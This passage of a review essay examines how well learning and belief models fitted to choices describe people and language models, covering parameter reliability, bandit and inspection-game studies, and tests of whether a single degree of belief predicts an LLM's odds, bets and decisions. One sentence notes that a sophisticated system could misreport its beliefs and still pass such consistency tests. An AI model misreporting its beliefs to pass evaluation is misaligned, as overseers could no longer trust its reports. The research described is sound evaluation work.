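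Some researchers now think that habit and weak control are compatible explanations. *Neural mechanisms underlying cognitive inflexibility in obsessive-compulsive disorder* argues that weak control may make old habits more likely to guide behaviour. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test unless somebody specifies how much each contributes, because a patient who keeps pressing would fit the theory whichever was responsible.

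### Whether the fitted numbers measure anything stable

The fitted parameters in these disputes are supposed to describe a person. A learning rate fitted to one game matters to a psychiatrist only if the same person would have a similar one a month later and in another game. Pike, Board and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* with 548 people in the UK, who did five tasks online. In one, participants chose between four doors whose chances of gain and loss kept changing. The others were a task requiring mental effort for points, one about exploring unfamiliar slot machines, a gambling task, and a version of the biased-reward task that Huys and colleagues had analysed. Two weeks later, 115 of the participants repeated all five tasks.

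Fitting to simulated data recovered nearly all the parameters accurately. The main exception was reward sensitivity in the biased-reward task, where true and recovered values correlated at only 0.46.

Stability over two weeks was more mixed. The average retest reliability was 0.43 when the researchers fitted each session separately, and 0.64 when they fitted both sessions together and estimated the correlation as part of the fit. The second method allows for the uncertainty in each person's estimate, so it comes closer to the stability of the underlying trait, while the first describes the estimates a clinic would have. In the biased-reward task, three of the four fitted parameters had a reliability of zero by either method. This does not refute the result of Huys and colleagues, because their task differed in several ways. For example, their participants had to discover which answer was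 rewarded more, whereas here the researchers told them. But it raises doubts about the reliability of the kind of task in which depression appears to have its largest effect.

The fitted numbers transferred poorly from one task to another. Learning rates appeared in the best-fitting equations for two of the tasks, but people with a high learning rate in one did not tend to have a high one in the other. The numbers that act as an inverse temperature were somewhat more consistent across tasks. The closest pair correlated at 0.23, or 0.35 when the researchers fitted both tasks together. In the retest data, grouping the numbers by task matched the correlations between them better than grouping them by what they were supposed to measure, though neither grouping fitted well. Learning rates from two tasks may therefore have little in common beyond their position in an equation.

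That undermines an assumption in the disputes about depression. In their simulations, Pike and Robinson assume that a person's fitted numbers can predict how that person would behave in tasks they never did. If learning rates do not carry over between real tasks, simulated behaviour in a new task may be a poor guide to what those patients would have done.

The links with symptoms were weaker still. Pike and colleagues had predicted that more depressed people would learn faster from punishment, as the 2022 meta-analysis suggested, but the correlation was 0.07 and not significant. Two of their other predictions had some support. Lower sensitivity to reward was associated with low mood when measured in the effort task, and with loss of motivation when measured in the biased-reward task. Both correlations were about −0.1, and neither appeared when the researchers used a standard questionnaire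 instead of their own combined scores. The second also nearly disappeared when they estimated it as part of fitting the model.

Noise accounts for part of this. A measure with a reliability of 0.43 that truly correlated at 0.3 with a symptom would show a correlation of only about 0.2, even if the questionnaire were perfect. The participants were also members of the public, most of them without severe symptoms, so differences that appear only in serious illness would be hard to see. Low stability can also reflect real change. If sensitivity to reward falls when people are depressed and recovers when they do, it should differ between sessions, but those differences should follow changes in their mood.

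Researchers have hoped to use fitted numbers to match patients with treatments, and to show early in a trial whether a drug is changing the process it is meant to change. The second use is closer to being practical because a trial compares groups, so it can tolerate a noisy measure, provided that the number is stable enough in people who receive no treatment. Choosing a treatment for one patient requires a much more informative measure. If the correlation between the fitted number and symptoms were 0.1, knowing a person's number would reduce the typical error in a guess about their symptoms by about half of one per cent.

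## Learning models fitted to the choices of language models

A learning rate fitted to one game turned out to be a poor predictor of how the same person would play another. With language models, it is not obvious what should count as the same participant or a different one, and researchers have to decide that before they can make the same comparison.

### Turning a game into text

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) used a typical set-up in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*. Their prompt tells the player to explore space, choosing between Planet X and Planet Y in each round and trying to find as much gold as possible. It then lists every earlier trip and what it found, and ends where the letter of the next planet belongs. A program reads the letter the language model supplies, decides by chance whether the trip finds gold, adds a line to the list and sends the whole prompt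 again. After 100 rounds, the program starts over with an empty list. Each run of 100 rounds counts as one participant.

The language model learns about the planets only from this list, whereas a person playing the same game would have to remember the earlier trips. Many of these studies also set the sampling temperature to 0, which makes the language model give its most probable answer nearly every time. Two runs then differ mainly because the gold turned up in different rounds, or because the program shuffled the names of the options.

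### Early results, 2022 to 2024

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) first tested GPT-3, a language model released before ChatGPT, on 12 written puzzles from psychology. It either solved each one or made a mistake that people commonly make. But the puzzles were famous enough that they may have been in its training text, and GPT-3 got one puzzle right but failed it when the puzzle's four cards were listed in a different order. So the researchers then tested it on games newly generated by a program.

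In one of these, GPT-3 saw four payouts from two slot machines and then chose either once or six times. Someone with six choices ahead has a reason to try the machine they know less about, and people do so, but GPT-3 did not. Even so, its winnings were slightly closer than people's to those of perfect play. It also tended to pick the machine that appeared more often in the list, even though the experimenters had chosen those plays. Binz and Schulz suggest that training to predict text is partly responsible, since a phrase that has just appeared is likely to appear again. If this version of the extrapolation explanation is right, GPT-3 should repeat earlier choices whatever the reward.

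GPT-3 also played the two-step task, with spaceships to two planets in place of the pictures and screens. After finding treasure by the less likely route, it was less likely to choose the same ship again, as a planner would be. Repeating phrases can't explain this, but naming whichever planet appears next to "treasure" in the text might. Each ship was named after the planet it usually reached, so the text for such a trip was roughly that the player boarded the ship to X, arrived at Y and received treasure. A system following that rule would answer Y, and it would match the planner in the other three combinations of route and outcome too. Giving the ships names unrelated to the planets would separate the two explanations.

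*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 language models in seven experiments. In one, each language model visited four imaginary casinos 24 times each, choosing a machine each time, and the researchers fitted the Rescorla-Wagner rule to ten runs per language model. They then fitted a version with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises, and called the difference between the rates an optimism bias. Almost all of the best-known language models showed a strong optimism bias. But the researchers did not compare this version with a model that tends to repeat its previous choices. A system that repeats its choices will look optimistic, because the fit can account for staying with a machine after a miss only by giving the miss little weight.

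Psychologists have linked some of these measures in people to behaviour outside the laboratory, but Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet done this for language models. The measures also varied considerably with the prompt. Planning scores in five of the language models rose by an average of 119% when the prompt included an instruction to take a step back and think about the key concepts first.

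Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, compared rival theories by testing whether language models learn what an option pays or only how it compares with the option next to it. In one of their five tasks, eight slot machines came in fixed pairs, with average payouts of $15 and $18 in the first pair, $21 and $24 in the second, and so on up to $33 and $36. After learning, the language model had to choose between machines from different pairs. A model that had learned only comparisons would prefer the $18 machine, which was the better of its pair, to the $21 machine, which was the worse of its pair.

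Their theory mixes the two kinds of value, using a weight ω (the Greek letter omega):

value = (1 − ω) × absolute value + ω × relative value

Absolute value runs from 0 for the lowest payout in the whole task to 1 for the highest, and relative value runs from 0 for the lower payout in the pair to 1 for the higher. Using the average payouts, the $18 machine has an absolute value of 0.14 and a relative value of 1, while the $21 machine has an absolute value of 0.29 and a relative value of 0. The $18 machine has the higher overall value when ω is above 0.125, even though it pays less. Its overall value is higher than the $27 machine's only when ω is above 0.3.

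Hayes and colleagues used BIC to compare eight learning models fitted to the choices of four language models. The eight covered every combination of three options: absolute or partly relative values, one learning rate or two (for outcomes that confirmed or contradicted what the learner expected), and one inverse temperature or separate ones for learning and testing. Learning models with partly relative values fitted best more often in every task except one, in which each machine gave either one point or nothing. Those with two learning rates or two inverse temperatures also fitted best more often than those with one of each.

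The weight ω averaged 0.13 with a plain list of payouts and 0.26 when the list also stated how the payouts in each round compared, so that the language model did not have to work this out. With the plain list, choices showed a clear bias towards relatively better machines in only two of the five tasks. None of the eight candidates had a term for repeating earlier choices, and Hayes and colleagues noticed that this omission mattered. The absolute theory with two learning rates reproduced part of the bias without relative values, probably because giving less weight to disappointing payouts makes a learner repeat its earlier choices. It could not reproduce the rest of the bias, which is the better evidence for relative value.

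They also found the bias in a language model with no fine-tuning, so it can arise from learning to predict text. Consistent with this, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected transcripts of psychology experiments from 208,021 people and measured how well language models predicted each response. Versions trained only on text predicted people better than versions that developers had turned into assistants, and within one family of models the gap was wider in newer generations. Reports from 2023 and 2024 that chatbots decide much as people do may therefore be a poor guide to current chatbots.

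### An employer, an employee and four theories

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of this kind so far. It tested 251 people and 2,099 "agents" in two games. Mentalization means working out what others believe and intend, and using that understanding to choose what to do.

In the first game, the player is an employee who decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. Working is the better choice if the employer is likely to inspect, and shirking if not. The employer was a computer program that adapted to the player's choices (the people thought they were playing against a person). The researchers fitted four theories of the player:

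- *No learning.* The player works with some fixed probability in every round.
- *Reward learning.* The player keeps a value for each action and updates it from the payoffs, without representing the employer at all.
- *Tracking the employer.* The player estimates the probability p that the employer will not inspect, and acts on it.
- *Anticipating one's own influence.* The player also allows for how the employer will react to what the player has just done.

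The last two differ by one term. Someone who tracks the employer updates p like this:

p ← p + α(e − p)

Here α is the learning rate, and e is 1 if the employer did not inspect and 0 if it did. Someone who anticipates their own influence adds a second correction, with its own weight λ (the Greek letter lambda):

p ← p + α(e − p) + λ(w − w′)

w is 1 if the player worked and 0 if not, and w′ is how likely the player thinks the employer considered this. Suppose p is 0.5, α is 0.3 and λ is 0.1. The player works, thinks the employer saw only a 20% chance of that, and the employer inspects. The tracker's p drops to 0.35. The other player's drops only to 0.43, because an employer who has just seen unexpected work has less reason to inspect next time. Both should work again, but the second with less conviction.

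In these two theories, p is much like a belief because it represents how somebody else will act and changes with evidence. Comparing them with the reward learner therefore tests whether explaining a player's choices requires a belief about the employer.

DeepSeek, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 each played under two prompts. One asked only for a choice, and the other asked the model to predict the employer's move first. GPT-5, which reasons before answering anyway, was given only the first prompt. The researchers scored the theories by leave-one-out prediction. They then ran a simulation check on each best-scoring theory and accepted a result if at least 97.5% of its simulated values lay within 5 percentage points of the real one.

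| Player | Best theory | Worked: real | Worked: simulated | Switched: real | Switched: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Anticipates influence | 33.6% | 35.2% | 45.5% | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek | Reward learner | 1.4% | 66.2% | 0.4% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | Tracks the employer | 39.6% | 34.2% | 39.3% | 39.6% |
| Gemini | No learner beat a fixed rate | | | | |
| Gemini, predicting first | Anticipates influence | 23.4% | 26.1% | 22.3% | 29.2% |
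| GPT-4.1 | Reward learner | 4.8% | 59.1% | 4.4% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | Anticipates influence | 46.6% | 43.6% | 69.6% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5 | Anticipates influence | 34.3% | 32.4% | 53.1% | 42.6% |

The simulation rules out the conclusion that DeepSeek learns from rewards, which the model comparison alone could have suggested. DeepSeek shirked almost every time, although the employer caught it so often that it earned far less than people did. When the reward learner is simulated making its own choices, it drifts towards working and earns about 50% more than DeepSeek. Like Palminteri and colleagues' repeater, it won the comparison because it predicted each choice from the player's real history.

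*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on human choices, shifted only weakly to the other option when it played a reversal task itself. The size of the shift also varied a lot from run to run.

None of the four theories describes DeepSeek's play in the inspection game well. DeepSeek worked in 1.4% of rounds. If it had worked with that same fixed probability in every run, it would have switched between working and not working in about 2.8% of rounds, but it switched in only 0.4%. A theory in which the player tends to repeat its last choice seems the obvious one to try, but it was not among the four.

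The theory that GPT-5 anticipates its own influence reproduced how often GPT-5 worked and what it earned, but GPT-5 switched between choices more often than the theory predicted. The theory still predicted its choices far better than a fixed rate did, so GPT-5 may track the employer in some way that the equations do not yet fully describe. Among the language models, only GPT-4.1, when it had to predict first, passed on all three measures.

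That prompt makes the success harder to interpret. It tells the language model to predict the employer and then choose, so we would expect theories in which the player does the same to fit better. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance, DeepSeek did not, and Gemini did worse than chance.

### Copies of one system as participants

The 2,099 agents are runs of four language models. Sohail and colleagues saw how this affects a fitted model when they checked whether the fitted values measured what they were supposed to. A player who gives more weight to their own influence should switch more often and earn more. This held clearly among the 67 people, but the links were weaker and only partial among the language models. The researchers concluded that only the people's results were interpretable.

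But the check needs participants who differ. The fit estimates a group average and how far individuals spread around it, and for every language model the estimated spread was close to zero. Fifty runs of DeepSeek under one prompt are like one person doing the task fifty times with their memory wiped in between. The runs can show precisely how DeepSeek plays under that prompt, but not that a higher λ goes with more switching, because λ is practically the same in every run. When the researchers first fitted the language models with the loose starting assumptions they had used for people, the group estimates did not converge.

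Repeated runs of one language model also distort ordinary statistics. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that fresh runs may well be independent draws from one language model's range of answers, but they are not independent in the way different people are. Counting them as people makes the sample look larger and the error bars narrower than they should be. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls this pseudoreplication, and recommends treating the language model, the condition or the test item as the unit. It says that about 20 language models are needed for a stable estimate of how they vary. Running one language model a hundred times as often shrinks the error bars tenfold but doesn't add a second language model to the sample. Hayes and colleagues had partly avoided the problem by fitting one set of numbers to each batch of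 30 runs.

The second game was rock-paper-scissors, with the letters J, Q and Z in place of the usual names, against programs of three levels of sophistication. People played 40 rounds against each program in turn. Each run of a language model was a separate conversation covering only one opponent, so the researchers combined three runs into one "participant". They justify this by noting that the theories include no memory of earlier opponents, and that combining the runs in other ways did not significantly change the fitted numbers.

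GPT-5 scored higher than people against every opponent and, unlike people, did better as the opponents grew more sophisticated. The best theory for people and for DeepSeek was one in which the player keeps revising a belief about how many steps ahead the opponent is thinking. When DeepSeek predicted first, the simpler tracking theory was best. The best theory for GPT-5 was another theory of nested reasoning, with a cruder rule for updating confidence. Each of these theories had a protected exceedance probability of at least 0.99. The sample for a language model is about 188 near-copies, so that probability shows only that more data from the same source keep favouring the same theory.

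Sohail and colleagues also report that GPT-5 formed more accurate beliefs about its opponents than people did. They calculated these beliefs from the players' choices, using the model that won the comparison for people rather than the one that won for GPT-5. The two models fitted GPT-5's choices equally well before the penalty for extra parameters. Players whose calculated beliefs were more accurate did not reliably score higher in either group. GPT-5's scores therefore show that it was skilled at the game, but the claim about its beliefs depends on a model that lost the comparison for GPT-5.

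DeepSeek's results from the two games show that the prompt was a better guide to the winning theory than the identity of the language model. When DeepSeek had to predict first, the tracking theory won both games. With the plain prompt, a reward learner won one game and a theory with nested beliefs won the other.

### Rigid choice or plain repetition

Wang and colleagues ran their planet game with DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5, 200 times for each combination of payouts and sampling settings. In one version, both planets gave gold on 25% of trips. People in an earlier study divided such choices about evenly, but the language models mostly settled on one planet. At the strictest sampling setting, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched planets after only 3% of trips without gold, and GPT-4.1 after 9%.

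The researchers fitted a value learner without a repetition term and limited its inverse temperature to between 0 and 5. With equal payouts, the fitted value was above 4.99 for every language model and setting. They interpret this as a real feature of the language models, which in their view learn slowly and then almost always follow their estimates, rather than as a distortion caused by the limit.

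A simple calculation counts against that reading. If a planet gives gold a quarter of the time, its estimated value will stay around 0.25, while a planet that the player ignores will stay near its starting value, which the researchers set to 0. With an inverse temperature of 5, the softmax rule then gives a 78% chance of staying, so the fitted learner should leave about one time in five, several times as often as DeepSeek or Gemini-2.5 did. It would need an inverse temperature of about 14 to stay 97% of the time. The estimate appears to be at the limit because the fitting procedure did not allow higher values.

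Raising the limit would improve the fit without showing that values drive the choices. As in the five-choice example, a value learner could imitate a repeater as long as the untried option started at 0. But the instructions say only that the chances of gold are unknown, so a starting value of 0.5 would be just as reasonable. With that value the theory fails badly, because after a few misses the learner would value Planet X less than the untried Planet Y, and it would leave sooner the more strictly it followed its estimates.

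Repetition is a simpler explanation for why the language models stay with one planet. By the fiftieth round, the prompt contains dozens of lines about Planet X and ends right after the word "Planet". A system that continues patterns will write X, as GPT-3 seemed to do with the slot machines. But repetition can't explain everything. The language models nearly always began with X, yet averaged over the runs DeepSeek chose the two planets about equally often. Many of its runs must therefore have moved to Y and stayed there, presumably because early choices of X went unrewarded. Most likely, rewards matter at first and the growing list takes over later, much like the habit process that Collins found in people.

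In the version with unequal payouts, X gave gold on 75% of trips and Y on 25%, and the language models nearly always chose X. This result doesn't help to decide the question, because a program that could type only X would also choose X.

In their closing pages, Wang and colleagues list a repetition term as future work and say it may show whether the inverse temperature reflects rigid choice or a misspecified model. This describes the evidence more fairly than their results section does. An experimenter could also test the point directly by replacing the list with a summary, for example that X gave gold on 11 of 44 trips and Y on 1 of 3. A value learner would have the same information as before and should choose in the same way, whereas a system that was continuing a pattern in the list would no longer have one to continue.

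### How much a good fit supports

A fitted model that passes every check, as the one for GPT-4.1 nearly did, is a compact description of how one language model plays one game under one prompt. It can be used to predict further rounds and can reveal a bias that average scores don't show. But the fitted numbers may not belong to the language model in the way that caution belongs to a person. Hayes and colleagues doubled ω by adding a comparison to each line. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, kept the prompt the same and only switched a language model's built-in reasoning on or off, which changed how much it explored and in what way. People's fitted numbers are unstable too, but the experimenter at least knows which person they describe.

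*Representation Without Control* (2026) draws a stricter conclusion from a study of whether language models treat a loss on paper differently from one already taken. Only the wording of the prompt distinguishes the two, so a model that reacts to the wording could reproduce the human pattern without representing the difference. The paper therefore treats behaviour under a prompt, on its own, as weak evidence for any hidden variable. That seems right for a single wording, but the evidence would be considerably stronger if the same fitted numbers also predicted choices after the wording, letters and layout were changed. This test would take little work.

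These games provide even less evidence about what language models want. The prompts set the language model's goal (gold, dollars or points), and the choice rule assumes that the model pursues it. None of the studies made the gold worthless halfway through to see whether the choices changed, as psychologists do with a rat's food.

The best candidate for a belief is p, the estimate of how likely the employer is to skip the inspection, but in the game p guides only one decision. If GPT-4.1 really believes that the employer will inspect, it should, in the same conversation, give matching odds when asked, take a side bet at those odds, and advise the next employee to work.

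## Whether one degree of belief predicts many answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, looked for this kind of agreement between odds, bets and decisions, though on other subjects. They asked language models many differently worded questions about one uncertain fact, then checked whether a single hidden number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict the answers. Like the interpretationists, they ask whether attributing a belief helps to predict behaviour, but they leave open whether a real belief requires more.

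### Sixteen questions about one patient

The uncertain facts came from three domains, with 500 cases in each. In one, the language model read a short profile of a patient from a US health survey, and the question was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves, and the question was whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it read two versions of a social-science survey, and the question was whether the first version produced a higher average response.

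Each case had 16 prompts, and every prompt repeated all the information. Three asked how likely the fact was, one as a number, one as a choice between five ranges, and one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. One was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 also specified when to say yes, by giving a probability threshold, the terms of a bet or the relative severity of two kinds of error.

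The fitted model gives each case a hidden number, z, between 0 and 1. It uses the logarithm of the odds, logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)), which is 0 when z is one half and negative when z is lower. Two equations link z to the answers:

stated probability = z on average, with random scatter

logit P(yes) = a + b × logit(z), where b is above 0

Each yes-or-no question has its own a and b. The coefficient b measures how sharply the decision depends on z. The question's decision threshold is the point where logit(z) = −a/b, at which the language model is equally likely to say yes or no. A similar equation covers the two questions with five options. The fitted model also assumes that the 16 answers are independent once z is known, so any correlation between them must come from z.

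Smolin and Wilder fitted these numbers separately for each language model and domain, using about four-fifths of the cases. In the remaining cases, they estimated z from some of the answers and predicted the others.

### Why the equations have to be simple

Without limits on the equations, one number could encode any behaviour. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the number 0.1011001110100 could record 13 decisions about a patient, one per digit after the decimal point. An equation that extracts the fourth digit would then give the fourth decision, even if the system made every decision by tossing a coin.

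Predicting withheld answers would expose the coin tosses, but not a system that screened patients when z was 0.1 or 0.3 and never when it was 0.2. That system would be perfectly predictable, but z would not be functioning as a belief about illness. In a blog post, Wilder argues that ruling out such cases requires some standard of rationality, much as inferring wants required Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions. The standard here is that b must be above 0, which means that the language model must say yes more often as z rises. This is a weak requirement because the threshold can be anywhere.

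Smolin and Wilder also tried a version with two hidden numbers and a version in which the link could curve, as long as it kept rising. Neither predicted the answers detectably better than the simpler model. The second hidden number should have helped if, for example, the language models had been unusually cautious about some patients for reasons unrelated to how likely the disease was.

### The same threshold in three wordings

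Most of the decision prompts came in matched sets of three. In one set, the first prompt instructed the language model to screen a patient if the probability of kidney disease was at least 33.3%. The second offered a bet that won 2 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. If the probability of disease is p, the bet is worth 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, which is positive when p is above a third. The third prompt described missing a case as twice as bad as screening a healthy patient. If screening a healthy patient counts as 1 unit of harm, the average harm is 2p without screening and 1 − p with it, and these are equal when p is a third.

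| Wording | If the belief is 25% | If the belief is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Screen at 33.3% or above | Below the threshold: no | Above the threshold: yes |
| Win 2 points or lose 1 | Worth −0.25 points: no | Worth +0.20 points: yes |
| A missed case costs twice a needless screening | Screening costs 0.75, not screening 0.50: no | Screening costs 0.60, not screening 0.80: yes |

A system that chooses only by the average result should therefore give the same answer to all three. The other sets used thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%, which match bets that win 4, 9 and 19 points.

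Weaker language models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to choose screening. Suppose that a language model has b = 3 for both wordings, but a threshold of one third when told to screen and one half when offered the bet. For a patient with z = 0.4, it will choose screening 70% of the time but accept the bet only 23% of the time. Its answers often contradict each other, yet the same value of z predicts both rates, because the language model compares it with a different but stable threshold for each wording. (Declining the bet might also reflect a sensible dislike of risk.) In GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three language models for which Smolin and Wilder plot the thresholds, these effects were largely absent and the fitted thresholds were close to the instructed ones.

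### How well the number predicts

The study covered nine language models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. Smolin and Wilder predicted the decisions from the answers to the three likelihood questions, and those answers from the decisions. One of their measures was how often the prediction correctly ranked two cases with different answers, where guessing would score 0.5. The most capable language models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60 to 90% of the variation in their answers. Scores roughly followed general capability, and the weakest language models were much less predictable.

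These predictions still relied on having seen the same kind of question before. In a harder test, the researchers replaced the separate numbers for each question with a shared a and b, and used the threshold t that each prompt implied:

logit P(yes) = a + b × [logit(z) − logit(t)]

They fitted this equation to two of the three wordings or two of the three domains and predicted the third, or left out a wording and a domain at once. For the most capable language models, the ranking score stayed close to 1 and the predictions explained about 60 to 80% of the variation. This is better evidence for a belief than the first result, because an equation estimated without bets or without games of Werewolf cannot have been fitted to their peculiarities. The weaker language models became considerably less predictable, so much of the earlier success in predicting their answers from one number depended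 on fitting the equation to their habits with each question.

Simply asking for a probability was nearly as informative as all the other questions together. For the best language models, that answer alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance above chance. Testers may therefore not need 16 questions to estimate a strong model's degree of belief, but if they ask only one, they cannot find out whether the stated probability guides anything else the model does.

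A language model's decisions can follow its stated probability and still ignore the stakes. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models gave useful estimates of their own confidence but kept answering when a wrong answer carried a heavy penalty. In the equation, this means their threshold did not change with t. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) let four language models withhold an answer after stating their confidence in it. The stated confidence was more closely related to whether they committed to the answer than to whether it was right. So a number that predicts decisions well may partly represent readiness to act rather than the state of the world.

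### Studies that found incoherence

Several studies had already reported that language models give probabilities that are inconsistent with one another. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. The probability of rain or cold should equal the probability of rain plus the probability of cold without rain. All four language models broke rules of this kind, though the larger ones made smaller errors. The models' errors were in the same direction as people's.

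Incoherent reports can come from coherent hidden probabilities. Suppose the hidden probabilities are 0.4 for rain, 0.3 for cold without rain and 0.7 for one or the other, but each report moves a fifth of the way towards 0.5. The reports are then 0.42, 0.34 and 0.66, and the first two add up to 0.76 instead of 0.66. Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation of this sort, called the Bayesian Sampler, in which a person or language model blends a few imagined samples of the event with a prior expectation. A rival theory based on random noise fits their data about as well. A system that answered 0.5 to every question would also err in this direction, so such errors are weak evidence for a hidden probability.

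Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for probabilities on open questions from a forecasting site, then showed them the market's odds and asked them to bet. A model that gives an event a 70% chance when the market gives it 60% should bet that it will happen. The direction of the bets matched the stated beliefs at most 79% of the time in any condition, and the GPT models were often inconsistent in most of their bets. Learning from the market's odds does not easily explain this, because moving part of the way from 70% towards 60% should make the bet smaller but not reverse it.

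The bets were far from random. Pal and colleagues asked for them under two goals, one of which penalised large losses more heavily, and the directions of the two sets of bets had a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.9. The bets may have reflected a stable degree of belief that the questions about confidence measured badly. But a language model that always bet on the favourite would be just as consistent, even with no view of its own about the event. Pal and colleagues think that poor measurement and unstable behaviour probably both contributed.

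A stricter requirement is that a language model's decisions should use no information about the fact beyond what its stated belief contains. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in four medical tasks. Suppose a language model reports a 30% chance of disease for each of a hundred patients but diagnoses the disease in only twenty. If those twenty turn out to be ill more often than the other eighty, the decisions contain information that the reports left out.

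All 16 combinations of task and language model failed this test, but the failures were mostly small for the stronger systems. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting the patient's condition by about 5 or 6% on average. For Llama 4 Scout, the reduction was 15%. The researchers also tested whether choices moved steadily in one direction as the stated probability rose. The choices clearly did so in nine combinations and clearly did not in one.

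Noise in the reports could explain some of the failures. A language model might believe that one patient has a 20% chance of disease and another a 40% chance, but report 30% for both and diagnose only the second. Its decisions would then seem to use knowledge beyond its beliefs, although it had acted on them. Smolin and Wilder reduce this problem by estimating z from all 16 answers. For their most capable language models, the decisions added little information about the truth, less than 5% on their relative measure. However, their version of the test is easier to pass, because the answers used to estimate z include the decision being tested.

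Neither approach can rule out deception. Yamin and colleagues describe passing as closer to failing to refute the stated belief than to proving it, because a sufficiently sophisticated system could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

### Whether beliefs change correctly

A belief should also change with evidence. The 16 questions do not test this because they all come with the same information. In another experiment, Pal and colleagues gave language models some of a patient's measurements, asked about diabetes, then revealed the rest and asked again. They also asked how likely the new measurements would be with and without diabetes, and used Bayes' theorem to calculate the correct change. A language model that starts at 30%, and considers the new measurements twice as likely with diabetes as without, should move to 46%. The actual answers differed from the calculated ones by roughly 24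 to 50 percentage points. For every language model except GPT-4o, the second estimate predicted the diagnosis worse than the first.

In that experiment the language models had to answer with one letter, which left no room for reasoning. They also had to give three separate estimates, and an error in any of them would make the change in belief look irrational. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for a language model to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian changes in belief, while others seemed to follow a learned shortcut. The shortcut often gave better results on later tasks than exact calculation, which suggests that the language models' assumptions about the evidence were wrong. Exact calculation from wrong assumptions gives wrong answers, so departing from Bayes' theorem can improve them and need not mean that the system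 has no belief.

Models' beliefs seem to change in a more orderly way when the evidence is easier to interpret. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues found that language models broadly followed Bayes' theorem when they saw flips of a biased coin, and that most errors came from poor starting estimates. The improvement may not last, though. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that updating in games became less Bayesian as the interaction went on.

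Some of the disagreement between these studies and Smolin and Wilder comes from the systems they tested. Smolin and Wilder's results for weaker language models would have supported a pessimistic conclusion, and *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) also found that larger and more capable language models updated more coherently. Size still matters among recent systems. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested language models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. These models acted against their own stated probabilities and changed those probabilities when only the stakes had changed. The researchers then trained each model on its own earlier estimates, paired with the decisions those estimates implied. The models' decisions became much more coherent, often even in domains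 and wordings left out of the training. Training can therefore make a model act more consistently with its beliefs without correcting them.

Other disagreements are about what counts as coherent. The imaginary language model with a higher threshold for bets would fail a test that required every decision to match its stated probability, even though a single hidden number predicts its choices well. Obeying the rules of probability is a separate requirement. Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested one of these rules and found that language models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on it. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven recent strong systems and found that their coherence on such rules varied about 4.5-fold.

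A person can believe that it will probably rain, and take an umbrella for that reason, even if the probabilities they give for rain and no rain don't add up to 100%. Breaking a rule of probability is therefore weaker evidence against having a belief, as defined here, than failing to act on it or to revise it when the evidence changes.

### A shared belief or the same text

Each of the 16 prompts repeats the full case, so the answers might agree only because they respond to the same text. Given a profile of a 70-year-old with diabetes and high blood pressure, most competent readers will say "likely", recommend screening and take the bet. If so, z measures how ill the patient looks from the profile, and no state in the model connects the answers.

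Accuracy would have a similar effect, since answers that are all correct must agree. *Latent Coherence* gives this some support, because language models tended to be wrong on the items where they were persistently incoherent. One could check this by estimating z from one language model's answers and using it to predict a second model's answers. If this worked as well as estimating z from the second model's own answers, z would describe the case rather than the language model.

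Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment compares answers about the same case. They used two language models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, and 30 cases from each domain. For each case, the model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about how likely the fact was, without being told to settle on a number. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece, which gave 750 answers per model and domain. About half of the variance in answers about the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If the answers about one patient had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points overall, the answers that followed a single piece of reasoning would still have a standard deviation of about 7 points.

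The researchers next sampled 20 pieces of reasoning per case and asked all 16 questions after each. Answers usually predicted each other better when they followed the same piece of reasoning than when they followed different pieces about the same case, sometimes much better. The profile and the correct answer cannot explain this difference, because neither changed within a case. When the reasoning made a player look guilty, the stated probability, the bets and the vote tended to shift together.

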